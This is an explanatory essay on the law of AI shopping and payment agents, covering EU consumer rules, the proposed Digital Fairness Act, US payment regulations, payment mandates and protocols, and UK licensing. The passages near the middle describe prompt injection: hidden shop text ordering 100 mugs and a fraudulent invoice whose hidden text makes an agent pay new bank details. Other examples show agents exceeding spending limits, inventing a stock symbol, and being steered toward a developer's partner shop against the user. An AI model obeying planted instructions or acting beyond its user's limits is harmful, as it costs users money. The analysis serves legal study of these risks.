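Consumer law is a more serious obstacle. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper by the law professor Christoph Busch for the think tank CERRE, argues that EU consumer law assumes a human makes the decision to buy. For example, an online shop must get the consumer to acknowledge explicitly that an order obliges them to pay, which is why checkout buttons in Europe say things like "order with obligation to pay". If the shop doesn't get this acknowledgement, the order does not bind the consumer. Busch considers it unresolved whether an agent can give the acknowledgement on the consumer's behalf.

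If an agent cannot make a contract for the buyer, he owes nothing for the 100 mugs, but he would also owe nothing if the agent had correctly ordered one. Shops could then hardly sell to agents. If an agent can make a contract for him, he has one for 100 mugs, but BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a right to cancel within 14 days without giving a reason. He would probably still have to pay the postage.

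The right to cancel is useful here because it does not depend on who erred. But it does not cover hotel rooms for fixed dates, so it would not help a traveller in another of Stern and Greenwood's examples, whose agent books a trip to Paris, France, instead of to a conference in Paris, Texas. It also protects only consumers, defined as natural persons acting outside their trade. A café whose agent placed the same order for mugs would have to rely on the shop's returns policy or on national contract law.

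### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* noted that the existing EU rules did not expressly mention the use of AI tools to conclude contracts. The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November 2026, would change this. It would also replace 27 national versions of the law on unfair commercial practices with a single regulation and add new rules for digital markets. The European Parliament and the Council of member states have yet to take positions on the proposal, which would apply 12 months after it enters into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

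Article 3 of the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act defines an "automated system" as software capable of making decisions and taking actions that have legal effects for its user, such as concluding contracts, without the need for human intervention, according to the law firm William Fry in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). This definition depends on what the software can do, while UETA's depends on what the user does with it. If a human approves each purchase, an agent may not count as an electronic agent for those purchases under UETA, but it would still be an automated system under the EU proposal because it could have acted alone. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, adds that the definition is separate from the AI Act's. The law firm Bristows therefore thinks it may cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules.

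Article 26 applies to businesses that make automated systems available to consumers. When consumers first use one, they would have to choose how much it may do alone, and they could change the choice at any time. The buyer's choice would affect what happens to the mugs:

- If he chose to confirm every contract, the agent would have to show him the price and the seller's identity before he agreed. He would presumably notice a total of €5,000.
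- If he chose to confirm only contracts above a maximum price of, say, €100, the result would depend on how the agent applied the limit. An order for €5,000 exceeds it, but a €50 mug does not, even if the agent buys it 100 times.
- If he chose no confirmation, the order would go through. He would keep his consumer rights, including the right to cancel, because the proposal's recitals state that using an agent does not waive them.

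Article 26 also covers conflicts of interest. If the agent's supplier receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has some other conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever setting the consumer chose. William Fry compares this to the duty of loyalty that a human agent owes. A supplier funded by subscriptions could let its agent buy mugs without asking, but the agent of a supplier that earns a 3% commission on them would have to ask first, which would have prevented the order of 100 mugs.

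The duties fall on the agent's supplier, not on every shop that sells to an agent. If the agent ignored the buyer's €100 limit, the supplier might have committed an unfair commercial practice. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that breaches of the new duties can lead to the general remedies for such practices, and that the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. But EU law on unfair practices has traditionally left the validity of contracts to national law. A shop that received a normal-looking order could still argue that the buyer owes it €5,000, and the buyer would then have to recover the money from the supplier.

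Busch welcomed the proposal. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) includes shopping agents among the subjects that the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, had left unregulated. Busch has some stake in the matter, since Dolejš reports that the Commission's impact assessment draws on his work. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when they use AI agents. One clear limit is that Article 26 excludes financial services. It would therefore not help the user in Proskauer's example, whose agent is told to buy shares in a company that isn't publicly traded, invents a stock-market symbol and buys shares in whichever company the symbol belongs to.

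### Terms the buyer never saw

Now suppose the agent orders the right number of mugs but bargains with the shop's own sales agent. The shop offers the mug for $40 instead of $50 if the buyer also takes replacement batteries at $12 a month for two years and agrees to settle any dispute by private arbitration. The agent accepts, which saves the buyer $10 on the mug but commits him to spending $288 on batteries.

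His not having seen these terms does not prevent a contract under UETA, because section 14 was written for exchanges between two electronic agents. Section 10(2) does not help him either, because he made no error. But section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary contract law, and Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, argues that disputes will arise over those terms. When a person clicks through a checkout, a court knows which page to examine, but when an agent does the buying, the assent might lie in the original instruction, a setting the user chose weeks ago, the agent's click or the payment. Each of these is evidence of something different. An instruction to buy a mug, for example, shows that the buyer wanted a mug but is little evidence that he agreed to arbitration.

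How much discretion the agent has also matters. Someone who names a product, a shop and a price leaves the agent little to decide, while someone who asks for "a good mug" lets it choose the seller and therefore the seller's terms. A court that borrowed from agency law could distinguish between terms that usually come with a mug, such as a returns policy, and a two-year battery contract that the buyer had given no sign of wanting.

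He could also argue that the terms are unconscionable. American courts seldom accept this about standard online terms, partly because the customer had a chance to read them. Patel points out that this reason is weaker when the customer never visited the page where the terms appeared. But an agent's acceptance doesn't make the terms themselves any harsher, and courts usually look for unfair terms as well as an unfair process. The battery purchase might meet both tests if the batteries cost $2 elsewhere, but an ordinary arbitration clause probably would not.

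In Europe, the buyer could cancel within 14 days if he learned about the batteries in time, but the shop may have sent the details only to his agent. Busch argues that many consumer rules are written for a human looking at a screen, so a shop cannot comply with them when agents deal directly with its computers. Article 27 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ease information duties when both sides are automated. That would suit automated sales but could make the buyer less likely to learn about the batteries before the 14 days run out.

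The buyer could even lose some legal protection because his agent bargained. The EU's directive on unfair contract terms applies only to terms that the parties did not negotiate individually. A shop could argue that its agent and the buyer's agent negotiated the battery contract. A court might reply that the consumer himself had no influence on it, but the shop's argument would be stronger if the buyer's agent had haggled over the term and won something in return. The directive protects consumers because they usually have to take a seller's terms or leave them, and an agent that can bargain over every purchase weakens that assumption.

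### How much attribution can settle

Attribution makes these rules fairly robust. The shop does not have to find out whether a human, a script or an AI agent sent an order, which websites struggle to do. The buyer cannot avoid his debts by giving the agent more freedom. UETA's definition of an electronic agent covered simple programs in 1999 and still covers agents that compare products and bargain over prices. Its drafters foresaw that software might come to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

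Attribution also makes a person answerable for the contract. But if an agent has no owner or user, its orders can't be attributed to anyone under section 9, and a seller that ships goods on credit may never get paid.

The main objection is that unpredictable agents weaken the link between a principal and an act. It seems unnatural to say that someone who asked for one mug intended to buy 100. Proskauer points out that UETA's comments assume a tool has "no independent volition of its own", and that this assumption may become harder to maintain as agents improve.

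But contract law does not require people to intend every detail of what they agree to. An employer may have to honour a bad bargain by a purchasing manager who had authority to make it, even if nobody else at the company would have approved it. The shop relied on an order from the buyer's account and could not see his instructions. If a private instruction could cancel the order, customers who merely regretted a purchase could claim that the agent had misunderstood them, and the shop would have to search the agent's records to prove otherwise.

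The objection is stronger when someone other than the buyer caused the surprise. UETA's comments base intention on the "programming and use" of a machine, as though the same person did both. But a company usually programs an AI agent and a customer uses it. Proskauer gives the example of a developer that programs its agent to favour a partner shop even when the shop is poor value. The purchase then reflects the developer's intention more than the user's. It may still be reasonable to bind the user to the sale so that an innocent shop gets paid, but the developer should then have to compensate the user.

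The seller may also cause the surprise. Busch warns about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent reads. Suppose the mug shop's page contained invisible text telling agents to order 100. Attribution alone would treat the order as the buyer's and let the shop profit from its trick. Courts could use the law of fraud to stop this, and the UN model law would probably stop it too, because a shop that planted the instruction would know the buyer did not expect the order. But Busch notes that EU law protects consumers from manipulative web design without giving equivalent protection to the agents that shop for them.

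Attribution works well for deciding whether a contract exists but much less well for deciding who should bear the cost of an agent's error. The rules on errors depend more on categories. Section 10(2) was written for a human who hits the wrong key, and the European right to cancel covers only consumers. As agents enter more of the orders, section 10(2) will cover fewer errors. A legislature could extend it to errors by a person's own agent, but only for cases where the shop had reason to notice the error or could take the goods back at little cost. Without that limit, shops would have to cover losses caused by their customers' choice of agent.

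According to Baker McKenzie, a recent California statute bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue, for example, that the harm was unforeseeable or partly someone else's fault. The statute concerns claims for harm, so it may not affect the shop's claim for the price of the mugs. It could help the buyer if he sued the agent's developer, but he would first have to deal with the developer's terms of service. Proskauer found that developers of early AI devices generally used their terms to disclaim responsibility for what the products did, and also asked users to cover the developers' losses if someone else sued.

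## Who authorised the payment

Contract law determines whether a buyer owes a seller money, while payment law determines whether the buyer's bank was entitled to take it from the account. If a thief buys a television with a stolen card, the card's owner has no contract with the shop, but the money may already have left the owner's account, and payment law determines how much the bank must refund. When an AI agent makes a payment its user did not want, the bank has to decide whether to treat it like the user's own payment or like the thief's.

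Authorisation is the payer's permission for a payment. Authentication is proof that the payer is there, such as a PIN or a fingerprint. People usually give both at once when they type a PIN at a till. But a thief who has watched someone type a PIN can authenticate a payment that the card's owner never authorised. Similarly, an agent with a saved card may pass all the bank's checks while spending more than its user allowed.

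Suppose a traveller tells an AI agent to book a flight to Chicago for at most $400. The agent pays $900 with the traveller's card. The airline is genuine and has reserved a seat in his name, so his loss is probably the extra $500. He asks his bank to reverse the payment.

### Debit cards

Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, limits what a consumer can lose to an unauthorised transfer. CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, published by the US consumer finance regulator, defines this as a transfer that "a person other than the consumer" initiates without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit. A "person" is a natural person or an organisation, so software is not one. There are three possible answers to who initiated the payment for the flight:

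- **The traveller**, who used the agent as a tool. In that case no other person initiated the payment, and it was not unauthorised.
- **The company that supplies the agent.** It is a person, and it had no permission to spend $900. But the definition excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave the card or login, until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer pay. The official commentary makes a consumer "fully liable" when a relative or co-worker exceeds their authority.
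- **Nobody**, because only software acted. The payment then falls outside the definition, which requires another person.

The traveller bears the $900 charge under all three answers. The bank could also argue that he benefited, because he has a flight. Combining the answers is unlikely to help him. He could argue that the company initiated the payment but that he gave his card only to software, so the exclusion does not apply. However, a court that treated the software's payment as the company's act would presumably treat the card as given to the company too.

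The word "person" would matter more if the consumer had never given the agent his card. Suppose an unfamiliar agent finds his card number in a leaked file and buys a flight with it. If a thief sent the agent to look for card numbers, the thief initiated the payment. If nobody sent it, a court could perhaps attribute the payment to whoever runs the agent. But if nobody runs it, a literal reading would leave the consumer unprotected because of a fact he had no way to discover. A regulator could fix this by covering any transfer that the consumer neither made nor permitted, whatever initiated it.

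eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits a consumer's liability to at most $50 if they report a stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft. Waiting longer can raise this to $500. A consumer who fails to report an unauthorised transfer on a statement for more than 60 days can be liable for all later transfers that an earlier report would have prevented.

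Lawyers disagree about how clearly these rules apply to agents. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, says there is little doubt about how they apply between user and bank. It says people who give their card or login to someone else, or to an AI, are generally liable for the resulting payments, unless they had told the bank that the permission had ended or the bank broke its own security procedures. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper by the Consumer Bankers Association, an American trade group, asks whether giving an agent permission to use an account counts as handing over a means of access, and what happens if someone hacks the agent.

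Goodwin's view seems right for an agent that merely overspends, but less convincing for one that has been hacked. CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treats a transfer as unauthorised if a hacker makes it using details stolen from a company the consumer had shared them with. Carelessness does not raise the limits on the consumer's liability, even if they wrote the PIN on the card, and a bank cannot use its terms to take these rights away.

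### Credit cards

Regulation Z, the equivalent rule for credit cards, looks slightly worse for the traveller. Under CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a use of the card is unauthorised only if the user lacked "actual, implied, or apparent authority". The bank could win by showing that the traveller's conduct made the agent appear to have permission, even if it had none. The commentary also makes cardholders liable when someone they gave the card to uses it beyond what they allowed.

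Regulation Z caps liability for unauthorised use at $50, and a cardholder owes nothing if a thief orders something online using only the number and other details printed on the card. If a stranger stole the number and bought a $900 flight, the traveller would owe nothing, but if an agent ignored his limit and bought the same flight, he could owe the full price. This difference makes sense as a way to make people careful about whom they trust with a card, but less so if they have no good way to tell a reliable agent from an unreliable one.

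Credit cards offer a second protection. If a seller will not resolve a dispute over a purchase, the cardholder can usually raise the same claims against the card issuer and withhold the unpaid part of the bill. Limits apply, including a $50 minimum and a rule about how far from home the purchase took place. This right does not help much here, because the airline sold exactly what the agent ordered. Goodwin sees more scope for disputes under a rule that covers goods or services consumers did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Goodwin warns sellers that customers who simply dislike what their agent chose may dispute the purchase on those grounds.

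Businesses have less protection. Their bank transfers fall under state commercial law. Goodwin explains that this law generally binds a customer to a payment, even an unauthorised one, if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. A company whose agent has the right login would therefore find it hard to recover anything from its bank.

### Strong customer authentication in Europe

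Suppose the traveller lives in the EU, and the figures are €400 and €900. The EU's payment services directive of 2015 requires "strong customer authentication" for most electronic payments. The payer must supply at least two of three things: something only they know (such as a password), something only they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For online payments, the approval must also be tied to a specific amount and payee.

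The traveller's phone should therefore ask him to approve €900 to this airline. If he refuses, the agent cannot pay. If he approves without reading the screen, he has authorised the payment and will probably have to bear the cost. The directive does not mention AI agents, but in practice it works much like a category-based rule, because a fingerprint check requires a human. It would have prevented the mistake, but it also prevents an agent from shopping while its user sleeps.

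A payment provider with low enough fraud rates can skip the check for payments of up to €500 that it considers low-risk, so a €400 fare might go through without it but a €900 fare should not. If the bank let the €900 payment through without the check and the traveller had not consented to it, the bank would have to refund him in full unless he had acted fraudulently. With a lost or stolen card, he would normally bear at most €50 of the loss, or all of it if he had been grossly negligent.

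Whether he consented is still open to argument. The bank could say that he agreed to whatever the agent chose. He could reply that he agreed to €400, and EU law has no express counterpart to the American exclusion for people who were given the card. He may also be able to claim a refund within eight weeks if he had allowed a travel company to charge his card without fixing the amount and the charge was more than he could reasonably have expected.

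| Who pays for the $900 (or €900) flight? | The traveller's agent ignored his limit | A thief used his card |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card | The traveller | The traveller bears at most $50 if he reports the theft promptly, and possibly more if he delays |
| US credit card | The traveller, unless he has a claim against the airline | The traveller bears nothing for an online order with card details alone, and otherwise at most $50 |
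| EU, traveller approved €900 on his phone | The traveller | Does not arise |
| EU, bank skipped the check | The bank, if he did not consent to €900 | The bank |

The EU is replacing these rules. The Commission proposed a Payment Services Regulation in 2023, and the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025. Under the Commission's proposal, a customer would go through strong authentication when giving a merchant permission to make future charges, but not for each later charge. This would suit an agent that reorders coffee from one shop. It would suit the traveller's agent less well, because he would have to give permission to a specific airline before the agent had chosen one.

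### When a page fools the agent

Suppose the airline is fake. The agent finds its website, treats it as genuine and pays $900 for a flight that does not exist. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published by the British security think tank RUSI, describes a similar mistake by a chatbot. After the shoe brand Russell & Bromley closed its website in 2026, fraudsters set up copies, and a scam-checking service found that ChatGPT listed some of them in answers to shoppers. Those shoppers still decided for themselves whether to pay, but an agent with a card could make that decision too.

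In the United States, the traveller would do better with a credit card. He never received the flight he paid for, so he has a good claim against the seller and can raise it with the card issuer. With a debit card, Regulation E would again probably not protect him, because the agent he trusted with the card made the payment. But if the fake airline kept the card number and charged another $600 the next day, the fraudster would have initiated the second payment. Regulation E should protect him against that charge, even though the fraudster deceived only the agent. The consumer isn't deceived in the CFPB's example of a hacked company either.

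Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse victims of "authorised push payment" scams, in which a fraudster persuades someone to send a bank transfer. The scheme covers consumers, charities and very small businesses for up to £85,000 per claim, but it does not cover card payments. The customer's bank can deduct up to £100 and recovers half of what it pays from the bank that received the money. If the traveller had sent £900 to the fake airline by bank transfer, he would get back at least £800 if the scheme covered him.

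RUSI doubts that the scheme covers a deceived agent. In its hypothetical case, a very small business lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, and the agent obeys. The business has two ways to seek a refund:

1. It could say that the payment was unauthorised. But British law lets a customer consent in advance, and the bank would reply that the business had told the agent to pay invoices.
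2. It could claim under the scam scheme. But the rules define a scam as one in which a fraudster manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer", and this fraudster deceived software.

The bank's two replies are hard to reconcile. It answers the first claim by treating the agent's payment as the customer's own act, although the customer knew nothing about it, but answers the second by treating the agent's mistake as something that did not happen to the customer. If the customer is treated as having made the payment, the customer should also be treated as having been deceived, in which case the scheme should cover the business.

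The best argument against this is that banks would end up insuring bad agents. A human victim can learn from a scam, and the scheme gives banks a reason to warn people at the moment they pay. When an agent pays, the customer isn't there to be warned, and the bank has no say in which agent the customer installs. This may be a reason to let banks recover some of the money from the agent's supplier, but it is a weaker reason to leave the whole loss with the customer.

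The EU's planned regulation would help less in this case. It would make payment providers refund customers tricked by someone pretending to be their bank, but the fraudster here pretended to be an airline.

### Mandates

Payment companies hope to avoid many of these disputes with mandates, which would record a shopper's permission much as GLEIF's credential does for a company. In the traveller's case a mandate could work as follows:

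1. The traveller sets his terms: one flight to Chicago on 12 March, at most $400, before the end of the week. He signs them with a cryptographic key on his phone, perhaps by using his fingerprint.
2. The agent searches for flights and presents the mandate to an airline along with the fare it wants.
3. The airline checks that the signature is valid, that the mandate has not expired and that the fare is within the limit.
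4. The bank or card network makes similar checks before it releases the money.
5. Everyone keeps a copy in case of a dispute.

A $900 fare would fail at the third step, or at the fourth if the airline skipped its check. A thief who stole the mandate could buy only a $400 flight to Chicago.

A mandate might also change the result under Regulation E, which makes the consumer liable until they tell the bank that the other person may no longer pay. The rule was written for customers who withdraw permission, and a spending limit does not withdraw it. But a bank that received a mandate for $400 and paid $900 could hardly argue that the limit was only between the traveller and his agent. No American court appears to have decided the point.

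Mandates are much less useful against bad choices made within their limits. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines a family holiday with a $5,000 budget. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and lets the airline's agent remove the checked bags from the booking. Every payment is within budget and every seller delivers what the agent ordered. Wagman writes, "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." Goodwin's example is a connecting flight that meets every condition the user set but leaves only an hour to clear customs and check the bags in again.

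Wagman proposes that mandates include the user's priorities and the situations in which the agent must ask, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". This helps with problems the user can foresee. An open standard described in PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) records the terms an agent accepts and pauses riskier choices until a person approves them. But users who have to foresee every problem, or approve every unusual choice, may find it quicker to book the flight themselves.

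### Protocols and card-network rules

In 2025 and 2026, several companies published ways for agents to pay. These methods differ mainly in how much they record about what the user wanted.

| Scheme | Owner | How it records or limits the user's permission |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google | The user signs the exact purchase if present, or sets conditions in a signed mandate if not |
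| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | The user confirms the purchase, and the seller receives a payment token limited to that seller and amount |
| x402 | Coinbase | It has no record of its own: the seller's server asks for payment and the agent's wallet pays |
| Intelligent Commerce | Visa | The network ties a card token to one agent, and the user sets spending caps, permitted sellers and approval thresholds |
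| Agent Pay | Mastercard | The network registers agents and gives them their own card tokens, which carry the user's limits |
| ChatGPT Wallet | OpenAI | The user approves each purchase with a security check |

A token here is a substitute card number that works only under the conditions attached to it. It protects against theft, but a token limited to $900 at one airline shows only that a person or program asked for $900. AP2 gives better evidence of what an absent user wanted, because the conditions come from the user rather than the agent. x402 uses a long-neglected web code for "payment required" and usually involves cryptocurrency. It suits an agent that pays a fraction of a cent for each page of data, since payments that small aren't worth disputing.

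OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes the most cautious design. The agent never sees the card details, and the user sees the items and the total before approving the payment, for example with a face scan. The traveller would have seen "$900" and could have refused. OpenAI launched the wallet on 13 November for subscribers to its Pro plan in the United States, after abandoning an earlier checkout inside ChatGPT. Sellers considered that checkout's 4% fee too expensive, according to Fortune (2026).

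The approval step may not last. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Wagman thinks the step should not last, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only "a faster checkout button". Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes a plan to let agents eventually pay without a manual checkout each time, within limits that users set.

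The card networks can also impose rules on their members. Goodwin reports that Visa requires companies that provide agent payments to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine, and even a company that follows them can face a claim from a user whose agent exceeded its authority. Visa told Fortune that it would handle disputes under essentially the same rules as for any other purchase. Those rules work well when goods do not arrive, but they were not designed for cases where the goods arrive as ordered and the customer never wanted them.

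### The IMF's three layers

The fullest official account of how agents could fit into payment systems is a note for the International Monetary Fund. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, published in April, start from a mismatch. An AI model may respond differently to the same request on two occasions, while a payment system has to treat the same instruction in the same way every time. Their answer is to divide a payment into three layers:

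- **Intent.** The agent turns a wish into a proposed payment. Told to buy the latest book on some topic at the best price, it searches, compares shops and perhaps negotiates.
- **Authorisation.** Fixed rules compare the proposal with the user's mandate, sanctions lists and the bank's own limits. They accept it, reject it or send it back to the agent.
- **Settlement.** The money moves from one bank to another. Nothing at this stage reinterprets or improves the instruction.

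AI can be freely inventive in the first layer, but the other two layers should stay bound by rules. The traveller's agent could propose a $900 flight, but the second layer would reject it and the agent would have to search for another.

Davidovic and Tourpe give several reasons for keeping AI out of the last two layers. Settlement is legally final, so a mistake may be impossible to reverse. Courts and auditors must also be able to establish why a payment went through. Engineers can make a model's answers more predictable, but this does not guarantee that anyone could reproduce a particular decision or give it a clear legal meaning. Errors could also spread quickly. Agents built on similar models might all decide to pay at once, leaving banks short of cash to settle that day's other payments.

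The paper offers the layers as a design principle, not a description of every existing system, and accepts that agents could in theory do some settlement work. Excluding them sacrifices some efficiency for legal certainty.

The boundary is less sharp for fraud checks. Banks have used machine learning to spot suspicious payments since the 1990s. Davidovic and Tourpe would let such models inform authorisation without performing it, but they also describe a Visa service that scores payments and automatically approves or declines them. The two can be reconciled if the decision is attributed to a fixed rule, such as "decline any payment that scores above 90". Even then, nobody may be able to explain to a customer why their payment scored above 90.

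A bigger limitation is that fixed rules can enforce only what somebody has written down. A spending limit can stop a $900 flight but not a $390 flight on the wrong day. Davidovic and Tourpe call a related legal problem the "instruction gap". Most payment laws trace each payment to an instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent, but someone who gives an AI agent a broad mandate may never instruct it to make a particular payment. Davidovic and Tourpe want a wider legal concept of authorisation, based on mandates that have clear limits and leave records. They also note that it is hard under current rules to distinguish unauthorised use from a user's negligence when an agent invents a fact and sends money to the wrong place.

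Davidovic and Tourpe recommend human approval for large or risky payments, but they warn that waiting for a person can delay other payments that depend on the first, and that people may be too slow when many things go wrong at once. They also want ways to interrupt agents before a payment becomes final. They would spread this power across the system and allow partial responses, because a single switch that stopped everything would attract attackers.

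They call for Know Your Agent only tentatively, saying that regulators need to consider the implications of moving from knowing the customer to knowing the agent, with verifiable identities that link financial bots to legal entities. They consider it essential to verify both the agent's identity and the authority its user gave it. The traveller's case shows why verifying authority matters, since his bank could have known exactly which agent was paying and still let it spend $900.

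### Who should bear the loss

Banks expect unhappy customers to come to them first. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that banks already have to prove that a disputed payment was authorised. This may be hard with agents, because a bank can see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper allowed, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported from a banking conference in November. At a 2025 meeting held by the association, some participants argued that banks should not be liable for incidents involving another company's agent if they did not know about it. According to RUSI, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has urged customers to understand the risk of a "liability transfer" when they let outside agents into their accounts.

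Sellers worry that banks will refund customers at their expense. When a card issuer reverses a payment, the seller usually loses the money and may already have delivered the goods. A seller with too many reversals can face penalties or lose the ability to take cards. Goodwin points out that large sellers can use contracts to shift this risk to the company that runs the agent, while small ones usually lack the bargaining power.

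Consumer advocates point out that the customer is least able to absorb a loss. American groups such as the National Consumer Law Center have long wanted Congress to extend Regulation E to payments that people were tricked into making. Suing the agent's supplier is a poor substitute for that protection. Participants at the bankers' meeting doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims, given the legal costs and the arbitration clauses in most online terms. A New York enforcement attorney at the November conference said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

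Wagman suggests asking who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The card networks set a precedent during the switch to chip cards, when they made whichever party had not adopted chips bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. Under this test, the agent's supplier should pay if the agent ignored a clear $400 limit, since a hard cap is easy to build. The bank should pay if it received the mandate and did not check it. The traveller should pay if he said "around $400, but I have to be there by noon" and the only flight that arrived in time cost $900. The fake airline is a harder case because more than one party could have helped prevent the loss. The supplier could screen websites better, but the bank that gave the fraudster an account could also have stopped the fraud, which is one reason British practice is to split the cost between banks.

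The test depends on knowing what the traveller said, and the supplier probably holds the only complete record, so a rule could make the supplier bear the loss whenever it cannot produce that record.

It is less clear who would write such a rule. The Consumer Bankers Association thinks new legislation is unlikely in the short term and suggests private rules that bind developers, merchants and banks. Wagman doubts that these will settle liability, because each party would prefer the loss to fall on someone else. The history of cards gives the bankers some support, since the major networks promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorised payments, which is more than the law requires. But the networks fund such protections through fees on merchants, which give merchants a reason to welcome cheaper ways to pay.

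The association warns that agents looking for lower prices may use new payment systems, such as those based on cryptocurrency, that Regulation E may not cover. If the fake airline offered $10 off for paying in cryptocurrency, an agent told to find the cheapest fare might accept. The traveller would then lose the right to dispute a $900 payment without knowing he had it.

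## Licensing by activity

Payment rules mostly decide who bears a loss after money has gone to the wrong place. Licensing applies earlier, because a business must satisfy a regulator before it can start operating. In finance, whether a business needs a licence depends on what it does.

In the UK, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 forbids anyone to carry on a "regulated activity" by way of business without authorisation or an exemption. Regulated activities include accepting deposits, advising on investments and arranging deals in them. Most firms get their authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a study of AI for the FCA's board, points out that the FCA can regulate these activities whether a bank, an insurer, a technology firm or even a dentist carries them out. (Some dentists arrange loans for their patients.)

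A company might break this prohibition if it runs an AI agent that gives investment advice and the law attributes that advice to the company. The offence carries up to two years in prison, and customers can usually recover what they paid an unauthorised firm.

### Same activity, same risk, same regulation

The economists Robert Merton and Zvi Bodie argued in the 1990s that the functions of finance, such as moving money and pooling risk, change more slowly than the institutions that perform them. If they were right, a rule about a function should last longer than a rule about banks. Regulators later turned a similar idea into a slogan. The European Commission used "same activity, same risk, same rules" in its 2020 strategy for digital finance. In 2023 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, based its framework for crypto on "same activity, same risk, same regulation".

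The slogan is misleading if two firms can do the same thing and create different risks. In a 2022 paper, Claudio Borio, Stijn Claessens and Nikola Tarashev, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, distinguish activity-based rules, which constrain an activity on its own, from entity-based rules, which constrain a firm as a whole. They argue that some risks need entity-based rules because those risks come from the way a firm combines its activities.

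Suppose a lender has £10 million of its owners' money and lends all of it to small businesses. A bank has £10 million from its owners and £90 million from depositors, and lends £100 million to similar businesses on the same terms. If a tenth of the money is never repaid, the lender's owners lose £1 million and the lender survives. The bank loses £10 million, all its owners' money, and depositors who hear about it may all try to withdraw at once. Rules about how to make a loan would not remove this risk, so regulators also require the bank to hold enough capital and cash for its business as a whole. An activity, taking deposits, still brings a firm under these rules, but the duties then cover everything the firm does.

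AI agents could create a similar risk without any agent's supplier taking deposits. Suppose two million people let agents running on the same model manage their savings. One morning the model classifies a bank as weak, and each agent moves £3,000 out. The bank loses £6 billion by lunchtime, although each transfer was lawful and perhaps sensible for the customer. Mills warns that a regulator looking at one firm at a time would not see this danger building up. Entity-based rules may not be enough either, because the agents could belong to a dozen firms. Mills suggests stronger powers over "critical third parties", suppliers such as cloud companies that many financial firms depend on.

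### Money transmission in the United States

American regulation of money transmitters shows that a rule's reach depends on exactly how it describes the activity. Federal rules define money transmission as accepting currency, funds or "other value that substitutes for currency" from one person and sending it to another person or place by any means. A business that does this must register with FinCEN, and nearly every state also requires a licence. The definition is broad enough that FinCEN could apply it to cryptocurrency without rewriting it.

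Suppose two companies sell agents that pay household bills. One company's agent sends instructions to the user's own bank, so the company never holds the money. The other company asks each user to put $100 into a shared wallet, and its agents pay from that. Users might hardly notice the difference, but only the second company accepts money from one person and sends it to another. It is therefore more likely to be a money transmitter, although an exception for certain payment processors might apply. This distinction makes sense if the worry is that a company will lose its customers' money, but less sense if the worry is that agents will pay criminals, which either company's agents could do.

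FinCEN took a similar approach to blockchain programs in its 2019 guidance. If a program accepted and transmitted value, the definition of a money transmitter could apply to the program, to its owners or operators, or to both. A rule based on activity can therefore cover software. But if a program that meets the definition has no owner or operator, the guidance does not identify anyone who can comply.

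### The British boundary

In Britain, the Treasury defines the boundary around regulated activities, which regulators call the "perimeter", and the FCA can recommend changes. In July 2026, after 140 written submissions, Mills concluded that the perimeter's activity-based foundation "remains broadly sound". A firm that uses AI to give advice or arrange transactions faces the same tests as a firm that employs people to do it, so the FCA does not first have to establish how much of the work software did.

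Mills found general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini more difficult. About 26% of people surveyed for the review trusted such tools for financial advice. The tools may shape what someone buys without clearly performing a regulated activity, and their makers avoid duties that a bank with the same influence would owe. Mills also expects the boundary with regulated activity to blur as makers earn money from referrals or paid placement. For example, an assistant that sends users to a particular lender for a fee begins to resemble a broker.

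The line between advice and guidance is the hardest to apply. Advice is, roughly, a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, while guidance gives information or narrows the options. Suppose a nurse is thinking of investing the £20,000 in her savings account. A leaflet that explains how funds work gives her guidance, while an adviser who studies her finances and tells her to put £15,000 in a particular fund gives her advice. Authorised firms can also give "targeted support", a recommendation designed for a group of people with similar needs.

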